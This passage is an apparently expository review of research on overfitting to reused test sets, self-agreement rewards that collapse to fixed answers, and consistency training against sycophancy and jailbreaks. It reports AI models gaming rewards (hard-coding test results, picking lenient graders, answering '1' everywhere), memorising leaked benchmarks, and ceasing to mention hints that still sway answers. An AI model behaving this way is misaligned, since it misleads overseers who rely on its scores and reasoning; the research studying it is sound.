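| 1,000 | 2.6 points | 32 points | 5.6 points |
| 10,000 | 3.0 points | 100 points | 10 points |

Thresholdout can do better still, because queries that reveal no overfitting add almost nothing to its error. The error grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the total number of queries, and with the fourth root of the budget, which is the number of cases of overfitting it can catch. A developer who wants to catch sixteen times as many cases must accept about twice the error or collect four times as many held-out examples.

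*Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) discusses the Ladder, a simpler mechanism for competitions. The Ladder gives feedback only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin. It guarantees an accurate estimate only for the best model so far, but a leaderboard needs little more.

### Why reuse often does less damage than feared

The worst case requires somebody to combine the answers as efficiently as possible, and ordinary research seems to fall far short of that. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images that researchers had used to compare models for almost ten years. They repeated the original procedures, taking images from the same sources and giving the labellers the same instructions. Accuracy on the new test sets was 11 to 14 percentage points lower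 for ImageNet and 3 to 15 lower for CIFAR-10.

Such a drop has three possible causes. Researchers may have adapted their models to the old test items, the new items may be harder, or the new sample may be unlucky. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, bad luck could explain only a point or two. To tell the other two causes apart, Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models. If researchers had been adapting to the old items, newer models should have gained less on the new test than on the old one. Instead, between AlexNet, an early neural network, and the best model in the study, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the old ImageNet test and by 28.2 on the new one, and the rankings barely changed. Recht and colleagues could also recover almost the original scores by choosing only the easiest of their new images, so they attributed the drop mainly to slightly harder images.

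Machine learning contests provide similar evidence. On the website Kaggle, competitors see their scores on one held-out set throughout a contest, and a second set, used only once, decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared the rankings from the two sets in over a hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

One explanation is that competing models make many of the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) showed that ImageNet models agree with one another far more than their accuracy alone would imply, and proved that such similarity limits overfitting. If a new model answers nearly every item as the last one did, testing it gives few new chances for a lucky score. Another explanation, from Feldman and colleagues, is that a score reveals less about the correct answers when each item has many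 possible answers. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, and their best attack on it gained only about 3% after 5,000 queries.

### Public test questions and language models

Developers of image models mostly learned about test items through scores, but language models can learn the items themselves because their vast training datasets may contain published tests. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compared scores on GSM8K with scores on 1,205 newly written problems of the same kind. The worst-affected models scored 8% lower on the new problems, but the leading models of the time showed little sign of overfitting.

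Results had worsened by November 2026, when *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested two Chinese models on DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's makers wrote the tasks from scratch to limit the chance that models had trained on them. On 89 tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in 75.8% of attempts and Kimi K3.1 Pro in 83.8%. On versions with altered requirements or starting code, their success rates fell to 62.5% and 68.0%. As with ImageNet, part of the drop could come from harder tasks, and comparing two models is not enough to separate the causes.

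One task asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale but specifies no vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. While solving tasks normally, it stated such hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

The same researchers looked for memorised tests in four base models, which have only been through pretraining. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, along with their reference solutions. It had the highest average of the four over 20 tests, but the lowest once the researchers marked every recited item wrong. This correction can overstate the problem, since the model might have solved some of those items without having memorised them. But it shows that a ranking can depend on leaked items, which the ImageNet results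 alone would not suggest.

### What carries over to alignment checks

The reward model experiments suggest that moderate training on an alignment check may improve a model even if heavy training harms it. To find the point where more training starts to make the model worse, the developer needs true labels, which are scarce for honesty. Nobody has a gold model that decides whether an answer was sincere, so people have to confirm cases in some other way. If Aouad and colleagues are right, a few hundred confirmed cases justify only a limited amount of optimisation, and doubling their number justifies very little more.

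In programming, hidden tests can partly substitute for a direct measure of the real goal. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents visible tests that exercise each feature of a program separately, and keeps back tests that combine the same features as a real user would. A developer can then compare the visible-test score, which is being optimised, with the hidden-test score, which is closer to the real goal. It is much harder to write an equivalent hidden test for whether a model means what it says.

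Alignment tests are also more exposed to adaptive reuse than ImageNet was. By the formula for adaptive queries with exact answers, fifty queries could produce an error of about 7 percentage points on a test with 10,000 items, but about 50 on a test with 200. Many alignment checks have only two outcomes, such as honest or deceptive, so they lack the protection that ImageNet gets from its many categories. A developer who reads each failed case and changes the training to fix it also gets far more information from the test than a single score would provide.

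Recht and colleagues' finding that rankings stay stable is also less useful here. Choosing an image classifier mainly requires knowing which one is better, but deciding whether to release a model requires knowing how often it deceives people. A ranking can stay the same even when every score in it is too favourable.

Thresholdout could still help a developer with enough test cases, but it only keeps the estimate of the pass rate accurate. If a model has learned to lie without setting off a lie detector, the developer will get an accurate estimate showing that nearly all its answers pass. The guarantee also holds only if the test cases are independent samples from the situations the developer cares about. Researchers usually construct alignment scenarios by hand, and a model that recognises them as tests may behave differently elsewhere, even if the developer looks at the results only once.

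## Experiments that reward a model for agreeing with itself

Agreement between samples is an easy check to turn into a training target because a developer can compute it without labels or access to the model's internals. Wang and colleagues used it in 2022 only to choose among finished answers. Since 2025, several groups have used it as the reward in reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics problems. Researchers can withhold the known answers to these problems during training, then use them to test whether the model improved and whether agreement between its samples still indicates correctness.

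### The majority-vote reward

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, describe a simple version. At each training step, the model writes n responses to a question. A program extracts the final answer from each response and finds the commonest one, â. The reward for a response y is

r(y) = 1 if the answer in y is â, and 0 otherwise

The training algorithm then compares each reward with the average for that question. If 20 of 32 responses give the answer 44, the average is 0.625. Those 20 responses each score 0.375 above the average and become more likely, while the other 12 each score 0.625 below it and become less likely. At the next step, the majority answer is recalculated from the updated model's responses, so the rewarded answer can change as the model changes. Once all 32 responses agree, every reward equals the average, and the question has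 no further effect on the weights.

This formula does not include the true answer. A model that gets every problem right in 80% of its attempts earns an average reward of 0.8, but a model that answers "1" to every question earns the full reward of 1. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) pointed out this weakness early on, using "0" as the fixed answer.

Suppose a developer uses agreement to check a model's answers. The model answers ten questions ten times each, and the developer trusts the most common answer to a question if at least seven of the ten responses give it. The most common answer is right on six questions, with 10, 9, 9, 8, 7 and 5 votes. It is wrong on the other four, with 7, 4, 4 and 3 votes, while the correct answer gets 1, 3, 2 and 0. Five of the six right answers pass the check, but only one of the four wrong ones does.

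If training raises each of these most common answers to ten votes, the share of correct responses rises from 54% to 60%, because the model stops making occasional mistakes on the six questions where its usual answer is right. But all ten answers now pass the test, including the four wrong ones. If training continues until the model answers 1 to every question, and 1 is the right answer to just one of them, only 10% of responses are correct.

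| Stage | Correct responses | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54% | 5 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 3.3 |
| Each question settled on its commonest answer | 60% | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| The answer 1 to every question | 10% | 1 of 1 | 9 of 9 | 1 |

The improved model and the ruined one both pass on all ten questions, so the developer needs some other test to tell them apart.

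### From early gains to collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion weights, on 16 problems per step with 32 responses to each. For comparison, they trained the same model on true answers. They tested both versions on competition problems that neither had trained on. Voting worked about as well as true answers with two of the three training sets. With all three, voting roughly doubled the original model's accuracy at its peak.

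The third training set, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder competition problems. Here too, accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with true answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at roughly 75% of the level that training on true answers eventually reached, and then collapsed. As accuracy fell, the model's self-assigned reward jumped and its divergence from the starting model rose sharply. The researchers had included a KL penalty to limit this divergence, but its coefficient was only 0.001. After 1,200 steps, the model's answer to every problem was 1, surrounded by incoherent text. Its entire response to a question about perfect squares was the word "espionage", a dash and the answer 1. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on this training set.

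Shafayat and colleagues suggest that hard problems make it easier for a model to give up on solving them and just answer consistently. The reward formula supports this. Switching to a fixed answer more than triples the reward if the most common answer to a typical problem gets 30% of the votes, but adds very little if that answer already gets 90%.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, which compared majority voting with rewards for the model's own confidence. Every method improved the model and then harmed it, and the methods differed only in how soon the harm began. The researchers explain that all these rewards sharpen the preferences a model already has, which helps when its confident answers tend to be right and hurts when they don't. The timing of the collapse depended mainly on the starting model, and training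 on small sets of questions avoided the collapse.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how little a collapsed model's answers may reveal about what it can do. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small general-purpose model, on science questions with the majority-vote reward. It improved for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps. At step 846, it correctly calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, and it derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel in another question. It then gave 0 as its final answer to both questions and earned full reward because all its other responses also said 0. Comparing the reasoning with the final answer would have revealed the problem at once. Of the models tested, only those specialised in mathematics improved under voting.

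Agreement can also rise faster than accuracy without a collapse. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and tracked the share of responses that gave the most common answer. This share rose much faster when the reward came from voting than when it came from the true answers. With voting, it soon reached its upper limit, and accuracy levelled off at around step 125. Voting still raised accuracy on these problems from 7.5% to 22.1%. Training on the true answers raised it to 62.7%, which Yang and colleagues treated as the highest score the method could reach.

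### Why wrong votes often do little damage

Voting works surprisingly well. On hard training sets, the most common answer to many questions is wrong, and rewarding it should make the model worse at those questions. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that also predicts when voting should fail.

They argue that looking at one question at a time is misleading. For each question, the algorithm computes a gradient, the direction in which to move the weights to earn more reward on that question. It adds up the gradients for a batch of questions and moves the weights once. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore hardly affects the model's output on its own question, and does harm only if its effect combines with those of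 other wrong labels.

To measure this, Wilson and colleagues compare the update that voting produces with the one that true answers would have produced from the same responses:

G_vote = (1 − β) G_true + E

Here G_true is the update from true answers, and E is the part of the voting update at right angles to it. They call β the shrinkage. If β is 0.1, the model moves only 90% as far in the right direction as it would with true answers, much like training with a slightly smaller step size. They call the length of E relative to that of G_true the misdirection, which measures how far the update pushes the model in other directions.

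How much wrong labels misdirect training depends on whether the errors on different questions are related. Suppose each question contributes a push of 0.2 units in a useful direction that all questions share, and each wrong label adds a push of 1 unit. In a batch of 100 questions with 25 wrong labels, the useful pushes add up to 20. If the wrong pushes point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 5, the square root of 25. In a batch of 10,000 questions with 2,500 wrong labels, the totals are 2,000 and about 50. But if the wrong pushes all point the same way, they add up to 25 in the small batch and 2,500 in the large one, outweighing the useful pushes in both. A larger batch therefore reduces the relative effect of unrelated errors but not of shared ones.

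Wilson and colleagues measured gradients in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. They compared directions using the cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for right angles and −1 for opposite directions. Even two updates from true answers differ if they come from different questions, so they corrected for this sampling noise. The corrected cosine between the voting update and the true update was 1, within the margin of error, in all five models. The errors from wrong votes were about as unrelated to one another as those from a random reward. In the first training batch of one model, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer but some correct responses. The voting update still pushed the model towards the correct answer on 82% of these questions, because the rest of the batch outweighed the wrong label.

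In another test, they flipped some of the true labels, either at random or by one rule for all questions. The rule marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right, so it favoured short responses on every question. The table gives the corrected cosine with the true update for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Values slightly above 1 come from sampling error.

| Labels flipped | At random | By the shared rule |
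|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random flips shrink the update without changing its direction. With 30% of labels flipped, a correct response earns the reward 70% of the time and an incorrect one 30% of the time. The difference is 0.4 instead of 1, so the update is on average 40% as large. If the shared rule flips 30% of the labels instead, the update points slightly away from the true one.

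Training a model on its own majority votes can correct majority answers that were wrong. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with 256 questions per step and tested it on 134 hard problems outside the training set. Before training, its majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps of training on votes, its majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as sampling variation would explain. A vote on one question cannot supply an answer that the model rarely gives, so these corrections must have come from training on other questions.

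### Why the equivalence is local

Wilson and colleagues call the equivalence local because it holds for each single update from the same weights, but the two methods produce different models. On the 500 problems of a standard mathematics test, training with voting raised the accuracy of single responses by 24 percentage points, and training with true answers raised it by 26. But when the researchers took a vote over 64 responses, training with voting had raised accuracy only from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training with true answers had raised it to 84.5%. Most of the gain from training with voting came from making single responses match the answer that would already have won a vote.

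Doubling the batch did not close this gap, and Wilson and colleagues do not fully explain it. One clue is that the errors of successive steps were slightly correlated. Over nine steps, they accumulated a little faster than uncorrelated errors would, though much more slowly than the useful signal.

The runs also lasted only 26 steps and used a single model from the Qwen family, whose members can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. Shafayat and colleagues saw collapse only after hundreds of steps, so the two results are compatible. The collapse also fits the shared-error explanation. If a model starts giving the same default answer whenever it is unsure, the wrong votes on many questions all push it towards that answer. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) likewise attributes collapse to the links between questions answered with the same weights.

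The distinction between unrelated and shared errors matters for checks on honesty. Arithmetic mistakes differ from problem to problem, but a tendency to flatter users or exaggerate success would produce the same kind of error on many questions. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to do worst where errors recur, for example in subjects with widespread misconceptions. If a model consistently tells people what they want to hear, its responses may agree closely, and a reward for agreement would strengthen the habit.

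### When a wrong majority becomes permanent

Results look worse when a model trains repeatedly on the same few questions. This happens in test-time reinforcement learning, where a model trains on the questions it has to answer and is rewarded for giving the answer that is most common among its own attempts. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems during this training in three models. Before training, the models could reliably solve 44.5% of the problems. They learned to solve only 0.7% that they couldn't solve before, and they got worse at 21.6% that they could initially solve.

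Overall accuracy can rise even when this training makes a model worse at many problems. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, got worse at 54% of the problems in one test, but its overall accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1% because it answered other problems more reliably. Qwen3-4B, which could already solve most of the same problems, got worse at only 0.8% of them.

These figures seem to contradict Wilson and colleagues, who found that voting corrected many more majority answers than it spoiled. The difference is probably due to how often the models saw each question. Wilson and colleagues drew fresh questions from a pool of 29,000 and tested the model on others. Lin and colleagues trained on a small fixed set, so the same wrong votes could repeatedly push the model in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues also expect voting to fail when questions are repeated.

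Lin and colleagues found that the correct answer often remains a strong competitor for a while before it disappears. On the problems that Llama-3.2-3B ended up getting wrong in that test, the correct answer at first won about 58% of the votes the researchers took, but almost none by the last third of training. The model rarely returned to the correct answer after that.

*The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied how this happens. Suppose a model answers B 55% of the time and D 45% of the time, and each training step takes a majority vote of three samples. D wins 43% of the votes, and each win makes D more likely at the next step unless all three samples agree. A few lucky votes can therefore put D ahead. But once B reaches 95%, D wins less than 1% of votes. Most votes are then unanimous and change nothing, and nearly all the others make B more likely.

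For two close leaders, Hwang and colleagues derived a formula for the probability that the initial runner-up wins in the end:

P(runner-up wins) = P(Z > g / (σ√η))

Z is a random number from the standard normal distribution, g is the logarithm of the ratio between the two leading answers' starting probabilities, η is the effective step size, and σ measures the noise that the votes add during training. The runner-up wins 31% of the time if g is half of σ√η, and 2% of the time if g is twice σ√η. Smaller steps make the model more likely to settle on the answer it favoured at the start, whether or not that answer is right.

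This formula assumes that training can adjust each answer separately. In a real network the answers share weights, so training that makes a third answer less likely may also make one of the leaders less likely. This effect was so large that Hwang and colleagues could have made the simple formula fit their results only by using a step size 12 to 40 times the real one. They therefore measured the links between answers before training and used them to simulate the race.

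They tested the predictions on multiple-choice questions with ten options and counted a question as decided once one letter reached a probability of 95%. The simulations predicted the winners better than a statistical model fitted directly to the outcomes. In the runs they continued for 300 steps, 1,792 questions were decided, and no other answer ever overtook the winner. The initial favourite won 68% of the time when they trained on 64 questions at once, compared with 83% when they trained on each question separately.

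A developer could use such predictions to reserve scarce labels for questions whose outcome is still open. The predictions do not show which answer is right. For the smallest Qwen model, the initial favourite was wrong and the runner-up right on 113 of the 500 questions, so a chance early vote for the runner-up sometimes helps. The experiments covered only single-letter answers and models of up to 7 billion weights, and it is unclear how well the predictions would work for long written reasoning.

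### Remedies, and which of them need true answers

Researchers have tried to keep the early gains from voting while avoiding the later harm. The table lists their main remedies and the information each one uses besides the model's current votes.

| Remedy | Additional information | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop training when accuracy on a small labelled set peaks (Shafayat and colleagues) | True answers to 1% of the training problems | Accuracy on other tests stayed close to its peak |
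| Train only on the easiest third of problems, judged by accuracy (Shafayat and colleagues) | True answers | No collapse in three passes through the problems |
| Train only on the easiest third, judged by agreement (Shafayat and colleagues) | None | No collapse in three passes through the problems |
| Take all votes from the original model (Shafayat and colleagues) | A frozen copy of the model | Stable training with similar accuracy |
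| Weaken or skip updates on contested questions, and give small rewards to strong minority answers (Lin and colleagues) | A record of earlier votes | The share of problems that Llama-3.2-3B got worse at fell from 60% to 28% |
| Weaken updates on questions with very few distinct answers, and weight votes by confidence (Yang and colleagues) | The model's confidence | Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 22.1% to 23.5% |
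| Reward reasoning that heads steadily towards its final answer (Zhang and colleagues) | The probability of each candidate answer during the reasoning | About as accurate as training on true answers |
| Train on worked solutions before using votes (Rahman and colleagues) | Solutions with correct final answers | Llama-3.2-3B improved under voting, which it had not done before |

Early stopping is the simplest remedy, and labelled problems provide a clear outside check on when to stop. One per cent of DAPO, about 174 problems, was enough to find the peak because it came at nearly the same step on every test set. The developer uses these labels only to choose a checkpoint, which puts little optimization pressure on them, but comparable labels for honesty are scarce.

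A frozen copy prevents the collapse for a different reason. Its votes vary by question and stay fixed during training, so a model that answers 1 to everything no longer earns full reward. But a frozen copy can't replace an outside check, because it has every misconception the model started with. It may also slow learning. Wilson and colleagues relabelled responses at step 20 with a frozen model's votes. These votes were right on 33% of the questions, close to the current model's 35%, but they delivered only 63% of the useful part of the update, compared with 98% for current votes. Shafayat and colleagues did not see much loss in final accuracy, so how much a frozen copy hurts probably depends on the length and setting of the run.

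A model has less to gain by cheating on easier problems. In Shafayat and colleagues' runs, the self-assigned reward quickly reached about 0.9, so giving the same answer to every problem would have raised it little. They warn that longer training could still lead to a collapse.

Lin and colleagues look for signs of trouble by counting how often the winning answer to a question changes. Changes are frequent while the outcome is open and become rare before accuracy visibly falls, which gives a warning without labels. But changes also become rare when the model settles on the right answer, so the method must flag a contested question as suspect whichever answer wins.

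Zhang and colleagues reward the reasoning instead of the final answer. At several points in each chain of thought, they measure which candidate answer the model considers most probable. In correct chains, the final answer tends to become the most probable early and stay so, while in incorrect chains the most probable answer keeps changing for longer. Rewarding this pattern makes it harder for a model to get reward by giving a fixed answer after unrelated reasoning. It also turns a second sign of correctness into a training target, so a developer can no longer assume that steady reasoning indicates a right answer.

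### What agreement shows after training

Preventing a collapse keeps the model useful, but agreement still becomes a less reliable check on accuracy. In Wilson and colleagues' voting run, which did not collapse, the average reward was at first 0.09 higher than the model's accuracy and later 0.15 higher. When they trained the same model on true answers, the gap stayed between 0.09 and 0.10. A developer who used the voting reward to estimate accuracy would have overestimated it by a growing amount.

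Agreement also rose in the run with true answers, even though that run did not reward it. Over 26 steps, the winning answer's average share of the votes grew from 38% to 55%, while the share of questions on which it was right fluctuated between 32% and 40% without a clear trend. So 55% agreement no longer indicated the same accuracy as it had before training. These averages do not show how well agreement still separated right answers from wrong ones. To find out, a developer would have to measure agreement separately for right and wrong answers.

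In one of Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, the separation disappeared almost completely while the model stayed accurate. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, using only its own votes. Its accuracy improved and did not collapse afterwards, probably because the updates faded once each problem had settled on an answer. By the end, the model gave a single answer to nearly every problem. Right and wrong answers therefore had almost the same level of agreement, as in the second row of the ten-question example, and agreement was no longer useful for telling them apart.

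A developer can keep some of this information by recording the votes before training. In the ten-question example, six questions passed the test before training, and the settled model is right on five of them, compared with one of the four that failed. The record becomes less useful as training changes which answers win. About a third of the questions in Hwang and colleagues' sets of 64 ended with an answer other than the initial favourite.

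## Experiments that train consistency across prompts

A majority-vote reward compares a model's answers to a single, fixed question. Developers can also vary the prompt and train the model to behave the same way on every version, which researchers call consistency training. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write its general objective as

L = E[ d( f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂) ) ]

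Here x is a request, and τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting it or of sampling a response. The function f returns whatever the developer compares, such as the responses or the activations behind them, and d measures how far apart the two results are. Training minimizes the average distance, L. Like the majority-vote formula, this one does not include the correct answer.

### A user who suggests a wrong answer

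Language models often agree with a user who is wrong, which is called sycophancy. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that asks "What is 2+2?" with the options (A) 5 and (B) 4. In a second version, the user first mentions liking answer A. A sycophantic model answers B to the first version and A to the second.

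Bias-augmented consistency training, an earlier method by James Chua and colleagues, trains the model's output to be consistent. The developer records the model's response y to the clean prompt, then fine-tunes the model to give the same response to the prompt with the hint. The loss is −log π(y | prompt with hint), which is 2.3 if the model gives y a probability of 10% and 0.1 if it gives y a probability of 90%.

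In activation consistency training, which Irpan and colleagues introduced, the developer records the original model's internal activations while it reads the clean prompt, then trains the model to reproduce them while it reads the version with the hint. The loss is the average squared difference between the two sets of activations, across all layers, over the closing text that both prompts share.

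Irpan and colleagues tried both methods on Google's Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both reduced sycophancy without lowering accuracy on ordinary questions. The researchers also tested the methods against jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in role play or other text to get past a model's refusals. Output training cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also refused more harmless requests that looked harmful. Activation training was much less effective against jailbreaks but caused fewer needless refusals.

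Agreement between outputs and agreement between activations turned out to be largely separate. When the researchers trained Gemma 3 4B to match its outputs across the two prompts, its activations on those prompts moved further apart. A developer who checked that model by measuring how similar its activations were would have seen the measurement get worse while the behaviour improved.

Both methods spread whatever the model does on the clean prompt to other versions of that prompt. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that this could make a model consistently unsafe, so they kept only prompts on which the original model had behaved well. The trained model's safety therefore depended on that filter, which required a separate judgement about good behaviour, since a model can behave consistently across prompts and still behave badly.

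### Models that stop mentioning the hint

Output training teaches the model to copy the whole response to the clean prompt, including any written reasoning. That response never mentions the user's hint, so the training discourages the model from mentioning it, whether or not the hint still affects the answer. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B, training on one type of misleading hint and testing on six. The researchers counted how often responses mentioned the hint on questions where adding it had switched the answer to the suggested one. After output training, both models mentioned the hint much less often, for the trained type and on average for the other five. The researchers interpret this as obfuscation.

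Their measure counts some switches that happen by chance, because they drew only one response with the hint and one without. If training removes most of the hint's real influence, chance accounts for a larger share of the remaining switches, and the model has no reason to mention the hint in those cases. But the same problem would affect their alternative method, which reduced hint-following in Llama by a similar amount on the untrained hint types without significantly reducing mentions of the hint. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop in mentions.

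The alternative matches only the rate of the unwanted behaviour. Each response to the prompt with the hint earns

r = −(p − p_ref)(T − p)

where T is 1 if the response follows the hint and 0 if not, p is the share of responses that follow it, and p_ref is the share that give the same answer without the hint. If these shares are 40% and 5%, a response that follows the hint earns −0.21 and one that resists it earns +0.14. No part of the reward depends on whether the reasoning mentions the hint. On GPT OSS 20B, the method reduced hint-following across the untrained types, which output training failed to do. It did make that model mention the trained hint less often, so it lessens the pressure to obfuscate but may not remove it. It also needs far more computation, because Imran and colleagues sampled 128 responses to each version of each prompt.

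### Consistency training on models that misbehave

Irpan and colleagues started from models that mostly behaved well. Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, asked what consistency training does to models that don't. They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion weights to produce 108 models with deliberate faults, of four kinds:

- Reward hacking: for example, the model hard-codes the results of tests or chooses a lenient grader.
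- Emergent misalignment: the model learns to give risky financial advice and then gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects too.
- Spurious correlation: the model learns to rate a restaurant review as positive if it mentions the ambiance.
- Sycophancy: the model sees about twenty examples in which it confirms a user's correct arithmetic, and then also confirms incorrect arithmetic.

The researchers applied seven methods. In five, the faulty model writes responses to new prompts, the method selects, filters, revises or grades them, and the researchers fine-tune the model on the result. The other two are the methods that use a hint. The table gives the average change in each fault's rate, in percentage points, for models with up to 20 billion weights.

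| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the response the model finds most probable | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Generate responses by three different procedures and keep the one a ranking model prefers | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Keep a response if it agrees with one in another format | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
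| Have the model revise its own draft | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Have the model grade its response and attach the score | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| Match outputs with and without a hint | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| Match activations with and without a hint | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |

Individual runs varied widely, so Africa and Mani also counted the runs in which each fault became rarer. Reward hacking fell in 63% of runs and emergent misalignment in 72%, but sycophancy fell in only 25%. Spurious correlations fell in half of runs, as would be expected by chance.

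The large effects in the last two rows may be the result of damage to the models' general abilities. Models trained with these two methods scored 26% and 28% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four options per question, where guessing gives 25%. Models trained with the other five methods scored about 52%. A badly damaged model may be unable to cheat on a programming task or correct a user's arithmetic, which could explain both the fall in reward hacking and the rise in sycophancy.

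Africa and Mani attribute the difference between their sycophancy results and those of Irpan and colleagues to their own starting models, which were already sycophantic and so often misbehaved on clean prompts too. That explanation fits poorly with their example of a clean prompt, which asks only for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and contains no opinion to agree with. A loss of ability seems at least as likely a cause. The rises under the first five methods are smaller but more trustworthy.

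The first five methods raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but left it almost unchanged in the instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to act as an assistant.

### When choosing the best-scoring response makes things worse

Several of these methods use best-of-n selection, which here means drawing k responses to a prompt and choosing the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove a condition under which this increases misbehaviour. Let η(s) be the probability that a response with score s is misbehaviour, and assume the k responses are drawn independently. If η never falls as the score rises, the chosen response is at least as likely to be misbehaviour as a random one, and increasing k never lowers that likelihood. If η never rises with the score, the opposite holds. Both results follow because drawing more responses tends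 to raise the best score.

Suppose half of all responses score high and half score low, and 50% of the high-scoring ones are sycophantic, compared with 30% of the low-scoring ones. A random response is then sycophantic 40% of the time. If two responses are drawn and the higher-scoring one is chosen, at least one scores high 75% of the time, so the chosen response is sycophantic 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 30% = 45% of the time. With eight draws, the sycophancy rate is almost 50%. If the rates for high-scoring and low-scoring responses are swapped, the chosen response is sycophantic 35% of the time with two draws and about 30% with eight. If both rates are 40%, selection makes no difference.

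A developer can measure η before training if they can recognise misbehaviour in a sample of responses. In most of Africa and Mani's measurements, η was nearly flat, varying by less than 10 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring tenths of responses. So little variation suggests that something other than selection caused most of the change.

### How much of the effect comes from agreement

Africa and Mani tested this by running three of the methods on Llama 3.1 8B with only one response per prompt, so there was nothing to select from. All three still reduced reward hacking, and two reduced it more than they did with any larger number of responses.

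The researchers then ran a control on four models. They had each faulty model write one response per prompt, choosing the most likely word at each step, and fine-tuned it on those responses without scoring or comparing them. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points, close to the average drop of 9.1 points for the five text-generating methods. Sycophancy fell by 0.7 points, whereas those methods raised it by about 4 points. Fine-tuning on self-generated text therefore seems to explain much of the drop in reward hacking, while selecting or revising responses seems to increase sycophancy.

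The evidence for the second half of this claim is weaker. In direct comparisons, only the method that checks agreement across formats raised sycophancy significantly more than the control did. Most of the methods also sample words with some randomness, so the lack of selection isn't the only difference between the control and those methods. Ranking responses from three different procedures cut reward hacking far more than the control did, so self-generated text doesn't fully explain that drop either. Africa and Mani say that a full causal account remains open.

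They suggest that consistency training weakens brittle habits, such as reward hacking, and strengthens coherent ones, such as sycophancy. Reward hacking takes many forms, whereas sycophantic responses follow a fixed pattern of praise and agreement. Their evidence is that responses from two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, diverged about ten times more on reward hacking than on sycophancy. This compares two models, so it is only indirect evidence of how stable a habit is within one model.

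The pattern also changed with model size. In ten runs on 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking rose every time, by 23 points on average, while emergent misalignment fell every time. Larger models may cheat more coherently, but ten runs are too few to establish this.

### Consistency as a sign of truth inside the model

Some researchers have looked for agreement in a model's activations instead of its responses. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search, which tries to find out what a model represents as true without using any labelled answers. They turn each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe reads the activations for each and returns the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the statements are true. The method adjusts the probe,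 but not the model, to minimise the average of

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they must for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve this by always answering 0.5, but the second term discourages that, as *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) explains. Two answers of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while answers of 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.0025.

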